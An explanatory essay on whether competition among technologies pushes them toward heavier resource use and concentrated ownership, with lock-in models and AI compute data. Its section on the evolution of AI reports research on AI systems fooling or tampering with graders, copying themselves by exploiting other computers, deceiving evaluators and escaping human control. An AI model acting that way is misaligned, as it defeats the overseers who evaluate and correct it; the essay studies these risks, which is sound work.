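# Whether competition among technologies drives them toward more resources and concentration without anyone intending it

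## The claim in steps, and the terms it uses

Competition among technologies tends to favour the versions that need the most resources and to leave a few owners in control of them, even when nobody intends either result. The idea comes from the economics and philosophy of technology. People now apply it mostly to artificial intelligence (AI), where the resources are chips, electricity and data, and the possible owners are a small number of companies and states.

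If the claim is true, watching for greedy or ill-meaning companies will miss much of the problem, because millions of ordinary decisions about which product to use would produce the same concentration even without such companies. If it is false, today's concentration probably has more specific causes, such as mergers or subsidies, that somebody could have decided against.

### The premises

The claim packs together several statements about cause and effect, which rest on different kinds of evidence.

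1. Variants of a technology spread at different rates because of their traits. A variant is one of several versions that serve the same purpose, so that adopting one tends to displace another. When the mix of variants changes because some spread faster on account of what they are like, that change is selection.
2. Adoption feeds on itself. Many technologies become more rewarding to adopt the more people have already adopted them, a condition that economists call increasing returns to adoption.
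3. A lead becomes hard to reverse. Moving to another supplier or technology costs users money, time or quality, and these switching costs hold them in place. Lock-in is the state in which a small change in price or quality no longer moves them to a rival.
4. The traits that win tend to need more computation, more data and tighter integration with other systems.
5. Few owners can meet those needs. Where the best version takes a fortune in equipment to build, most would-be suppliers drop out.
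6. The established technology gains political protection, meaning laws, subsidies, liability limits, purchasing rules or expected rescues that help it survive against rivals.
7. None of this needs anyone to intend the result. Buyers pick what suits them and engineers improve what sells, and the concentration follows.

Each of these can be true while another is false. Hydroelectric power spread because of its merits, but its adoption does not reinforce itself without limit. In *Increasing Returns*, a short account of his own theory, the economist W. Brian Arthur points out that Norway has a limited number of good sites for dams. Once power companies have used those, each further plant costs more, and hydropower ends up sharing the market with oil.

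The standard keyboard shows a single design winning without an owner. The economic historian Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, told how American typewriter makers of the 1880s sold machines with rival key arrangements. One of these, the "Ideal" keyboard, had ten letters in its home row that suffice to write over 70 per cent of English words. But the new method of touch typing had grown up around the QWERTY layout, and between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars, which had no mechanical need of QWERTY, began to offer it as an option. From then on competing companies sold the same layout. It took no more metal than the layouts it beat, since a layout only rearranges the same keys. (Economists still argue over whether a better one lost.)

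Driving on one side of the road is a case of lock-in that uses no extra resources. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers have no preference for left or right. Each side becomes more rewarding to use as more drivers choose it. If one side gets far enough ahead by luck, perhaps because a dog ran into the road one morning, everybody joins it. After that, offering individual drivers a small reward to switch sides would probably have no effect. Economists call such an outcome path dependent because it depends on the order of earlier events and not only on tastes, costs and technical merit.

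Real roads fit the picture fairly well. Traffic keeps right in 165 countries and territories and left in 75, and neither rule needs more tarmac or fuel than the other. Sweden changed sides on 3 September 1967, but it took a government to move every driver at the same hour. So lock-in withstands small inducements, but a large coordinated push can still break it. The law also enforces the driving rule, so political protection is present in this case even though the premises about resources and ownership don't apply.

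Much of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one: whether one design wins, whether the winner is the one that uses more resources, and whether few owners control it. Self-reinforcing adoption and high switching costs may be enough for one design to crowd out the rest, but neither implies that the winner uses much electricity. A few owners will control the winning design only if something else happens too, such as costs rising beyond what most suppliers can pay or a law shutting out rivals. A graph of the growing computation used for AI models is therefore evidence about resources, but it doesn't show who will own the models in ten years.

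Nobody needs to intend the overall pattern, though people do intend their own actions, such as buying a typewriter, learning a trade or selling more machines than the company across town. David wrote that the whole arrangement of machines, typists and typing schools "was nobody's design". Some companies do plan to dominate a market and succeed. The premise is only that the concentration would have come about without such a plan, so finding a memo setting out such a plan in a company's files would not refute it, and failing to find one would not confirm it.

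### Variants and the AI terms

What counts as a variant depends on the purpose. In Arthur's example, steam, electricity and gasoline competed to power the automobile in the 1890s. By 1904 the steam car came in dozens of forms, including the Stanley and the White. Steam and gasoline engines were variants at one level, and the Stanley and the White at a finer one, because a buyer who chose one had no need of the other. Likewise, two chatbots that answer the same questions are variants, because a company that adopts one has less use for the other. A chatbot and a program that predicts the shape of proteins are not variants, even if they work in similar ways, since a laboratory may well want both.

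Technologies "compete" here when one person's adoption of one technology makes adoption of another less likely. The term does not imply that technologies strive for anything.

An AI model is a program that learns its task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. What it learns is stored in its parameters, a very large set of numbers. Most of these are "weights", which set how strongly one part of the program affects another. Training means repeatedly adjusting the parameters so that the model makes fewer mistakes, and training compute is the total computation used to produce the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a broad survey of the research, says the first stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It estimates that developing a leading system from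 scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Inference compute is the computation done each time somebody uses the finished model, for instance to plan a trip, so its total cost rises with every question asked. A developer pays for training once per model, however many people then use it, which gives a seller with many customers a lower training cost per customer than a small seller has.

A model can also use more or less computation on the same question. "Reasoning" systems work through a problem in explicit intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more computation at the time of use. For most of the past decade, gains in ability came largely from bigger training runs. Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025 the gains had come increasingly from refining models after the first stage of training and from extra computation at the time of use. So "the variant that uses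 more computation" can mean a model that took more to train or one that takes more to run, and a firm may well lead on one measure and trail on the other. The expectation that more computation helps rests in good part on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's error and its size, training data and training computation.

An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. With a closed model, users send requests to the developer's computers and get back only the output. The developer of an open-weight model may still keep the training data and code private, and users have to find the chips to run the model, but the developer can no longer cut off someone who has downloaded it. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four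 months on an index of overall ability over the first part of 2026.

Integration is the least precise term in the premises. People seldom use a model on its own. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface, filters, web access and links to other applications. A system is tightly integrated when it connects to so much else (a company's files, its other software, the habits of its staff) that replacing it would mean changing those things too. Integration can make a product both better and harder to leave. The claim depends on both effects, and each needs its own evidence.

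### One design, or one owner

Design concentration means most users adopt the same technical approach, whoever supplies it. Ownership concentration means only a few firms or states control the supply of a technology or its inputs. People use the word "dominance" for both, and many arguments about AI switch from one meaning to the other unnoticed.

AI is a clear case of design concentration. Most of the leading general-purpose models share an architecture called the transformer, which has a mechanism for picking out the parts of an input that matter most to its meaning. But sharing an architecture has not meant sharing an owner, since the twelve language systems that Bengio and colleagues list as examples come from twelve different developers in North America, Europe and Asia. Railways show the same pattern over a longer period. Over half of the world's railway routes use a single track gauge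 of 4 feet 8½ inches, according to Douglas Puffert's encyclopedia article on path dependence, and many separate companies and administrations have built to it.

The degree of design concentration depends on how closely one looks. Transformers differ in size, training data and the refinements that follow the first stage of training, much as gasoline cars still differed after they had displaced steam cars. Someone arguing that AI has converged on one design will describe it in less detail than someone arguing that it is varied. Both descriptions can be accurate, so a claim about design concentration should specify the level of detail.

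AI chips are the clearest case of ownership concentration. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The estimate misses some chips, and it converts different chips to a common unit by their top speed, which is only a rough guide to how useful they are. Even so, a rise of eight percentage points in under two years is considerable. This rise did not require a single chip design, since the count includes Google's and Amazon's own AI chips as well as chips from Nvidia and AMD.

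The 71 per cent figure is also limited because it describes only an input, the chips. Some AI developers train on their own chips and others rent them from specialised providers, so the chips and the model may belong to different companies. Thousands of organisations can also run copies of an open-weight model, possibly all on chips that belong to the same five firms. The answer to whether control is becoming concentrated can therefore differ for chips, models and the products people use.

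The theory of lock-in alone cannot settle who ends up owning the technology, because Arthur assumed for simplicity that his competing technologies were open to everyone and left out patents, trade secrets and owners' strategies. Economists call such technologies "unsponsored". The assumption fits keyboards and driving rules, but it fits AI models much less well, since most of the best ones have an owner who sets the price and decides who may use them.

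### Where the idea comes from

The oldest root of the claim is technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society. Scholars often trace the term to the American economist and sociologist Thorstein Veblen. The French philosopher Jacques Ellul gave a famous and gloomy account of the view in the 1950s, and in a more recent version technology's influence depends on military and economic competition. Economists supplied a mechanism in the 1980s. Alfred Marshall had remarked in 1890 that where every firm enjoys increasing returns, the market goes to whichever gets a good start, but he could not say which firm that would be. Arthur treated the build-up of a market as a process open to chance, David added the history of the keyboard, and Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro analysed products that gain value as their network grows. Four leading journals rejected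 Arthur's paper over six years before it appeared as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). The newest strand applies the theory of evolution to AI. It took off with Hendrycks (2023), who expects in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition among companies and armies will favour AI systems with undesirable traits. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) questioned in *The Selfish Machine* how far natural selection can explain the development of AI, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) continued the argument in *Reply to Boudry*. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) have since studied the question experimentally in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, using small populations of AI agents that go bankrupt or leave modified copies behind.

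## When the spread of a technology counts as selection

The spread of a technology counts as selection when it gains share over its rivals because of its own traits. If every chatbot doubles its users in a year, there is no selection, because each chatbot's share stays the same. There is also none if a chatbot gains share only because a fire destroys a rival's data centre. The distinction matters because selection could push technologies in one direction year after year, for instance towards heavier use of computation, without anyone intending it.

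### The three conditions

The usual test comes from biology. In *The Units of Selection*, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions, and a population changes as long as all three hold. First, individuals in the population differ. Second, individuals of different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates. Third, fitness, meaning an individual's contribution to later generations, is heritable, so parents who leave many descendants tend to have offspring who do the same.

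These conditions allow any mechanism of inheritance, including culture, and do not require scarcity. Lewontin gives the example of two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. If one strain divides faster, its share of the population rises. Selection can therefore occur in an AI market even when every company is growing.

Which variant does better depends on the environment. In laboratory experiments that Lewontin describes, an original type of self-copying RNA and a mutant each doubled every minute in an ordinary mixture. When the experimenters added a substance that interferes with copying, the original took 4.1 minutes to double, while the mutant, which was resistant, took 2.0. Similarly, the same AI model, if it needs a lot of computation, may spread when chips are cheap and lose ground when they are expensive.

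Lewontin also warned that biologists had plenty of theory about selection on things other than individual organisms but almost no direct evidence of such selection. Showing that a technology meets the conditions for selection is easier than showing that selection explains much of its history.

### What AI models, designs and firms pass on

Philosophers of biology distinguish replicators, such as genes, which pass on copies of their structure, from interactors, such as organisms, which meet their environment "as a cohesive whole" (*Units and Levels of Selection*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). For an AI product, the replicator is the file of trained parameters, and the interactor is the working service with its price, speed and filters. Customers choose the service without seeing the file, so a mediocre set of parameters can multiply if its owner gives the service away with popular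 office software.

Trained models meet the conditions in a simple way. They differ, an operator can copy the file exactly, and a model that suits more people runs on more machines. A model's offspring are its additional running copies or adopters, and its fitness is the factor by which its use grows over some period. But exact copying creates no new variants. Boudry and Friederich consider such copying, which is how most computer viruses spread, a marginal case of natural selection because it can only change how common the existing variants are.

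Developers create new variants by modifying a model or training a successor, so a model's "offspring" is the next model in the line, which may share no parameters with it. Hendrycks argues that this is still inheritance, because developers who train from scratch reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Under the theory, inheritance requires only some resemblance between one version and the next.

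Designs also pass from company to company. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Microsoft issued the last version of Internet Explorer in 2022 and moved to Edge, which runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Selection favoured Google's design, which spread to Microsoft, but Microsoft still competed with a browser of its own.

Writers disagree about how far such borrowing weakens the comparison with biology. Boudry and Friederich think that natural selection "loses traction" as lines of descent tangle, because a product that combines ideas from five competitors has no clear parent. But bacteria also pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from quite different lineages, and they adapt faster as a result. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, an article on the evolvable AI debate, compares this with a language model finding and adding the code it needs. Borrowing may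 make it hopeless to trace which model descends from which, but anyone can still measure what share of new models use a given design and whether that share is rising.

Firms fit the conditions less well. They differ, they keep many of their habits from year to year, and some grow faster than others, but they seldom have anything like offspring. Boudry and Friederich put empires and human societies, which grow without clear acts of reproduction, among the marginal cases. For calculation, one can treat growth as reproduction, so that a firm that doubles in size counts as two units.

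Selection at one level can also work against selection at another. In the mould *Aspergillus*, one mutant particle multiplies inside the cell at the expense of the normal kind, but a mould that contains only the mutant dies. Similarly, if an AI company's customers switched to its most expensive model, and each answer cost the company more than they paid for it, the model would spread within the company while the company shrank.

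Researchers decide which training runs to continue, managers which models to release or retire, customers what to pay for, and investors whom to fund. All of these choices select among AI systems, but few of the people making them have the whole population of systems in mind. Most choices in a market are what Darwin called "unconscious" selection, in which people simply favour the specimens they like best and alter the breed without meaning to. He distinguished this from "methodical" selection, in which a breeder aims at a result.

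### Survival without maximising

The economist Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, showed that selection can work even when the participants understand little. He objected to economists' common assumption that firms maximise profit, because under uncertainty each action has a range of possible results, and "choose the action with the maximum profit" gives a manager no guidance. His explanation relied on the results instead of the firm's reasoning, since firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear however they chose their actions.

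Alchian wrote that survivors may seem to have adapted themselves when really "the environment has adopted them". He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so eventually all the traffic is on that road, because everyone else has run out of petrol. An economist who knows where the petrol is could have predicted this, though no traveller planned it. If somebody moves the petrol to another road, the pattern of traffic changes even though no traveller changes course.

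To survive, a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, however far they all fall short of the best that anyone could do. A computation-heavy way of building AI could therefore win simply because nobody had tried a good method that used less computation. Where investors cover losses for years, survival depends partly on the ability to raise money, so companies can survive without making a profit if their plans appeal to investors.

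Alchian also recognized that long survival can be due to luck. In an example he borrowed from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the early winner loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing by chance alone. A company's long survival is therefore poor evidence of selection unless one knows how many companies started and whether the survivors share a trait that the failures lacked.

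*One analogy can hide another* (2009) recounts that both evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximisation have since claimed the article as support. The defenders read too much into it. If only profitable firms last, the survivors will look more sensible than the entrants did, but they won't necessarily look like profit maximisers.

### Measuring selection with the Price equation

The Price equation divides a change in a population's average into two parts. One comes from some variants spreading faster than others. The other comes from the variants themselves changing as they pass from one period to the next. In symbols:

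Δz̄ = Cov(w/w̄, z) + E[(w/w̄) × Δz]

Here z is the trait, such as the computation a variant uses, and z̄ is its average over the population. Similarly, w is the factor by which a variant spreads, and w̄ is its average. Δz is the difference in z between a variant and its successor. E means an average over the original population. Cov, the covariance, is the average of the product of w and z minus the product of their averages. It is positive when variants with a high z tend to spread faster than the rest.

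Suppose four variants start with equal shares of the users.

| Variant | Computation used | Spreading factor | Share before | Share after | Computation after a 20 per cent cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 25% | 20% | 0.8 |
| B | 2 | 0.9 | 25% | 22.5% | 1.6 |
| C | 4 | 1.1 | 25% | 27.5% | 3.2 |
| D | 8 | 1.2 | 25% | 30% | 6.4 |

The average use at the start is (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) / 4 = 3.75. The spreading factors average exactly 1, so the number of users stays the same and only the shares change. With the new shares, the average is 0.20 × 1 + 0.225 × 2 + 0.275 × 4 + 0.30 × 8 = 4.15. Selection has raised the average by 0.40, which is the covariance.

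If engineers also cut every variant's use by 20 per cent, the second term becomes −0.20 × 4.15 = −0.83. The total change is 0.40 − 0.83 = −0.43, and the average ends at 3.32. Average use falls even though selection favours the heavy users as much as before. A cut of just under 10 per cent would cancel the effect of selection.

So neither a fall nor a rise in the average settles whether competition favours heavy users. The average also doesn't determine total use. If every spreading factor were one and a half times as large, the shares and the average of 3.32 would be the same, but there would be 50% more users and total use would rise by about a third.

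The example also shows that selection alone can raise the average only so far. If the process repeats with the same factors and no engineering, variant D gradually takes over and the average approaches 8, but it can never pass 8 because no variant uses more. A thousandfold increase in computation must therefore come largely from people building bigger variants than any that existed before, which counts towards the second term. Competition may be why they build them, but the covariance does not include that effect.

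The covariance also does not identify a cause. It would still be 0.40 if variant D had grown because of a deal that puts it on every new phone. Showing that computation itself helped D spread would require comparing variants that differ in computation and little else.

### The argument over AI

Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may come to dominate AI development because competition weakens the safety measures companies would otherwise apply. He calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, with or without intent. One of his examples illustrates lock-in. If one AI system is easy to switch off and another is so bound up with daily operations that removing it would be a nuisance, people will tend to remove the first and keep the second, regardless of which is better.

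That example is persuasive because it relies only on ordinary convenience. Another example requires stronger assumptions. Hendrycks expects an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" to outperform one told never to break it, because the first has more options. Whether it does depends on fines, courts and customers, and therefore on people who may be trying to select against the first agent.

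Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. They note that many ordinary markets do too, because new products descend from earlier ones and survive only if consumers buy them. They object that the conditions don't specify who selects. Hendrycks establishes natural selection in this broad sense but then, they argue, draws conclusions that hold only for selection without a selector. Dogs have undergone intense selection, and many breeds became gentle and obedient because breeders killed aggressive animals or stopped them from breeding. By the usual biological criterion, a population is domesticated as long as people control its reproduction. AI systems meet this criterion because people decide which ones to develop and release.

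A domesticated technology can still be dangerous, because the result depends on what the selectors want. Some breeders wanted fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Boudry and Friederich argue that competition need not undermine the selectors' aims. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for market share, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash and partly because of regulation. Early critics of nuclear power predicted that competition would lower its safety standards, but the standards rose.

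These cases show that competition can reward safety when failures are public and easy to blame on somebody, as plane crashes are. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI could be harder to govern, because it has far more uses than a reactor and engineers understand its inner workings much less well. They compare people who build AI to plant breeders before genetics, who sometimes produced poisonous potatoes without knowing why.

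The dispute sharpened in April 2026, when Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The paper describes systems whose components and learning rules could undergo Darwinian evolution. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry equates these with his own domesticated and feral cases. The two sides therefore share most of a framework but disagree about how long people can remain in control.

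*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives two reasons for doubt. First, farmers bred animals for traits such as meat or wool that didn't affect whether people could control them, while developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could itself help a system deceive people and escape control. Second, any imperfect control selects most strongly for whatever gets around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The three scientists conclude that human control over AI reproduction has to be complete.

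Boudry replied in the same journal in July 2026 that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close this danger was. In their response, they added that testers can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. They also cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves without being explicitly asked to, and by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They granted that evolution had not produced these abilities, but argued that such abilities could make an ecosystem scenario possible.

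Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders judged only by behaviour until recently, and dogs turned out well enough. He also denies that language models deceive in the biological sense. A moth with misleading wing markings leaves more descendants because the markings fool predators, but he argues that a deployed model gains no future copies by misleading anyone. Francis Heylighen (2026) reaches a similar view in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, for a different reason. He argues that organisms evolved a drive to maintain themselves, while a language model takes its goals from whoever is using it.

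Boudry and Heylighen are more convincing about drives so far, because nobody has shown many generations of AI systems growing steadily more self-preserving. Boudry's point about copies is weaker. Developers decide what to release, and customers decide what to keep, partly by how good the answers seem. Hendrycks had already observed that people who try to reward a model for being right actually reward it for what they believe is right. A model can therefore gain adopters by seeming more useful than it is, even if it has no drives.

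The camps disagree less in practice than their rhetoric suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, note that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until somebody says how to measure it. They propose adding an assessment of evolvability to existing AI risk management, so that officials can tell when a deployment has crossed the threshold between the two.

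### The mathematical models of 2026

If the trait in the Price equation is fitness and variants never change, average fitness can only rise. In the four-variant example, the average spreading factor rises from 1 to 1.025 after one round, only because the faster spreaders now hold more of the total. Biologists call this Fisher's theorem. It no longer holds once successors differ much from their predecessors, as they normally do in AI.

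*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Kenneth Harris, 2026) models programs that design their own successors. People decide how much computing power each program gets, and that amount is the program's fitness. Designs branch like a tree and never return to an earlier form. The programs do not communicate, and they do not adjust to one another or to human behaviour.

On these assumptions alone fitness need not rise, and it can even fall to zero if each program designs a slightly worse successor. What counts in the long run is how well a program's whole line of descendants does, so a program that does well itself but designs poor successors loses out. Harris gets a guarantee by adding two conditions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of founding a line that reproduces it faithfully. Fitness then converges on the highest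 value that the process can reach. (He calls the second condition "locking", which has nothing to do with users who cannot leave a supplier.)

Harris's result on deception is the most relevant to human choice. If a program gets computing power for fooling its evaluators as well as for its real ability, evolution increases both ability and deception. He suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement, but that would help only where programs cannot interfere with the test. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that in a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, much of the activity of roughly 1,200 AI agents went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

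Lo and Zhao start from the novelist Samuel Butler's 1863 guess that machines would treat people kindly because they depended on them. In their model, an "aligned" AI system spends some of its resources on serving people, while a "self-directed" one spends everything on its own replication. Serving people therefore leaves an aligned system with less for replication, and it brings no competitive advantage if the benefits also reach rivals that contributed nothing. But systems built on the same technology tend to fail together, and if people restore the helpful ones first, those systems gain an advantage by recovering sooner.

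This works only while people can tell helpful systems from the others and the systems need people to restore them. If people judge too inaccurately, or AI systems become too good at repairing themselves, selection favours systems that don't help at all. People may also stop making the effort to judge, because each person benefits when others make it. Penalties can work, but weak ones change nothing and very strong ones favour systems that only look compliant or avoid inspection. The behaviour that controls produce can also fade once the controls end.

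Both models derive their results from assumed rates of reproduction and don't measure how AI systems actually spread. Neither addresses whether the winners use more computation or who owns them. But Lo and Zhao's point about shared benefits still applies to AI. If an AI system that uses less electricity eases the strain on a power grid, its rivals' customers benefit as much as its own, so the relief gives nobody a reason to switch. Using fewer resources helps a system spread only to the extent that it lowers the price or improves the service for the person choosing.

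### What human choice can and cannot produce

Selection by people can produce results that none of them wanted. Breeders who chose bulldogs for their flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. Similarly, if the AI systems that give better answers also use more computation, customers who care only about the answers will raise the average amount of computation used. This can happen even if people choose deliberately and the machines aren't selfish. The domestication argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that markets will breed AI systems with a will to survive, but not to doubt that markets can shift the mix towards systems that use more computation.

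Human choice is a poor filter for qualities people cannot see. It can favour products that only look good, or that are hard to remove, about as readily as products that are good. It can also select only from variants that someone has built. A technology keeps its advantage only while people's reasons for choosing it stay the same, so a steep rise in the price of electricity could reverse that advantage without any change in the technology.

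The worked example held each spreading factor fixed. Under increasing returns, a variant's factor rises with its share, so it can win mainly because it was already ahead and much less because of its other traits.

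## How adoption of a technology feeds on itself

Increasing returns to adoption have several sources, which differ in how long they last and whom they benefit. Some make the technology itself better or cheaper, while others depend on what other people own, make or expect.

### Sources of increasing returns

Engineers improve a machine partly by seeing how it behaves in service, so later buyers benefit from the experience of earlier ones. Economists call this learning by using. Arthur gives the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once designs had spent time in the air. Developers may improve AI products in a similar way, using the data their users generate. The effect can run out because a mature design has fewer faults left to find.

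Unit costs also fall as sales grow when a product is expensive to develop but cheap to copy. According to *Increasing Returns and the New World of Business* (Arthur, 1996), the first disk of Windows cost Microsoft $50 million and each later one cost $3. The average cost is then about $53 per copy for a million copies and $3.50 for a hundred million. The larger seller can therefore undercut the smaller one and still make money. The cost of training an AI model can be spread over more sales in the same way, though the cost of running it cannot.

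A third source is the network effect, in which a product becomes more useful to each user as more people join. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) gives the standard example of the telephone, which is more useful when there are more people to call. The size of the network depends on whether different firms' products work together. If the customers of two telephone companies can call each other, they form a single network, and the bigger company's phones are no more useful than the smaller one's.

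Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks therefore tend to oppose compatibility, even when society as a whole would gain from it. Firms with small networks tend to favour it, sometimes even when it would leave society worse off. When all products are compatible, the only possible outcome in their model is that the firms share the market equally. So network effects can lead everyone to adopt a single standard that no one controls.

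Complementary products have a similar effect. People buy a computer partly for the programs that run on it, and programmers write for the computers that people own. In the early 1980s, the growing number of people using Microsoft's DOS operating system encouraged companies such as Lotus to write software for it, and that software attracted more users. Repair services also affect adoption. Foreign car makers at first sold fewer cars because buyers knew fewer experienced mechanics could service them. Training encourages repeat purchases too, because an airline that has trained its pilots and mechanics on Airbus aircraft only needs to update that training for the next Airbus.

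Buyers' expectations can decide the winner before anyone has bought anything. In Katz and Shapiro's model, buyers first guess how large each firm's network will be. The price a firm can then charge is what the most eager buyer would pay for the product alone, plus what buyers think the expected network is worth, minus the total number of units that all firms sell. The total is subtracted because selling more units means reaching less eager buyers. The model sets production costs at zero, and each firm does best by selling a number of units equal to its price.

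Suppose the keenest buyer would pay 10 for the product alone, and buyers value a network of 12 users at 14. If everybody expects firm 1 to get 12 customers and firm 2 to get none, firm 1 can charge 10 + 14 − 12 = 12 and sells 12 units, as people expected. Firm 2 could charge only 10 + 0 − 12 = −2, so it stays out. If everybody had expected firm 2 to win, firm 1 would have stayed out for the same reason, even though the two products are identical.

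### Arthur's model of two technologies

In his 1983 paper, Arthur isolated the effect of past adoption by leaving out expectations, prices and owners. Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Each person chooses between them when their old machine wears out, and keeps the one they choose.

When technologies A and B have equally many users, half the people (R-adopters) prefer A and the other half (S-adopters) prefer B. An observer knows everybody's tastes but not whose machine will wear out next, so each new arrival is equally likely to be either type. Arthur calls these unknown timings "small events." They need not be truly random, as long as they are too fine for the observer to see.

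| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-adopter | aR + r × nA | bR + r × nB |
| S-adopter | aS + s × nA | bS + s × nB |

Here nA and nB are the numbers of people who have already adopted each technology. The terms aR, bR, aS and bS are what each type of adopter would get from each technology with no earlier adopters, with aR larger than bR and bS larger than aS. The terms r and s are how much each earlier adoption adds, and returns are increasing when both are positive.

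An R-adopter naturally prefers A, but chooses B once B's lead passes DR = (aR − bR)/r and outweighs that preference. Similarly, an S-adopter gives up B for A once A's lead passes DS = (bS − aS)/s. Suppose R-adopters value A at 30 points more than B, S-adopters value B at 10 points more than A, and each earlier adoption adds one point. Then DR is 30 and DS is 10, if a tie goes to the technology in front.

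As long as A leads by less than 10 and B by less than 30, R-adopters take A and S-adopters take B. Each arrival is therefore equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. Once A leads by 10, S-adopters also take A, and its lead can only grow. If B gets 30 ahead first, everybody takes B. If people keep arriving, the lead is certain to reach one of these two barriers eventually.

The odds follow from the fairness of the coin. Each arrival is as likely to raise A's lead as to lower it, so the average lead over all possible histories stays at zero. If P is the chance that A wins, the lead ends at +DS with probability P and at −DR with probability 1 − P. So

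P × DS − (1 − P) × DR = 0, which gives P = DR/(DR + DS).

With these numbers, A wins with probability 30/(30 + 10), or 75 per cent. Half of the adopters prefer each technology, but A is three times as likely as B to take the market because A's supporters are harder to win over.

The square of the lead can be used to calculate the expected length of the contest. If the lead is d, the next adoption makes it d + 1 or d − 1, and the squares of those two values average d² + 1. Each adoption thus adds one, on average, to the squared lead. The average number of adoptions before the lead reaches a barrier is therefore the average squared lead at the end, which is 0.75 × 10² + 0.25 × 30² = 300, or DR × DS.

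The market can look evenly balanced when the contest ends. If A reaches its barrier on the 300th adoption, it has 155 users and B has 145. Every later adopter will choose A, although market shares alone would suggest a close race.

### Constant and diminishing returns

Arthur compared this result with two other cases. Under constant returns, past adoptions make no difference, so R-adopters always take A and S-adopters always take B. The lead still fluctuates, but it grows much more slowly than the market. After 10,000 adoptions it is typically around 100, or one per cent of the total, and each technology's share approaches half.

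Under diminishing returns, a technology becomes less attractive as more people adopt it, for example because demand raises the price of its materials. If each adoption in the example took away one point instead of adding one, even R-adopters would choose B once A led by more than 30, and even S-adopters would choose A once B led by more than 10. These barriers push the lead back towards zero, and the two technologies again end up with half the market each.

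Arthur used four properties to describe the three cases. An outcome is efficient if the options people passed over would not have brought greater benefits than those they took. It is flexible if a small tax or subsidy can always affect later choices, and predictable if an observer's forecast of market shares gets ever closer to the actual shares. It is ergodic if different sequences of small events almost always lead to the same shares.

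| Returns to adoption | Necessarily efficient | Necessarily flexible | Predictable | Ergodic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Diminishing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Increasing | No | No | No | No |

Constant returns fail the test of flexibility simply because everybody has a fixed preference that a small subsidy does not change. Under increasing returns, a small subsidy may work early on, but it has no effect after a technology has passed its barrier. An observer can predict that one technology will take the whole market, and can calculate the odds, but cannot tell which one.

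Historians often explain a technology's success by looking for ways it was superior. Arthur argued that this reasoning is sound under constant or diminishing returns but not under increasing returns, where a technology may have become superior because people adopted it. Whether actual markets have settled on worse technologies is a separate, empirical question.

### Increasing returns and resource use

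In the model, a payoff is the value of what a technology produces minus the cost of its inputs, so computation, electricity and materials count only through their cost. A simpler case, in which all adopters are alike, shows how a technology that needs more resources can lose.

Suppose technology A is worth 10 + n to its next adopter and technology B is worth 4 + 3n, where n is the number of people who have already adopted the given technology.

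| Adopter | Payoff if everybody takes A | Payoff if everybody takes B |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 4 |
| 2nd | 11 | 7 |
| 3rd | 12 | 10 |
| 4th | 13 | 13 |
| 5th | 14 | 16 |
| 100th | 109 | 301 |

The first adopter chooses technology A because it offers 10 points and B offers only 4. The second also chooses A, which now offers 11, while B still offers 4 because nobody has adopted it. Everybody after that does the same. If they had all chosen B, everyone from the fifth adopter onwards would have been better off, but the first three would have lost 12 points between them, and none of them has a reason to accept that loss.

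Increasing returns entrench whichever version of a technology gains an early advantage, whether it needs more resources than its rival or fewer. They could, for example, shut out an AI system that is expensive to run at first but would improve quickly with use. A general trend towards heavier use of resources therefore needs some further explanation.

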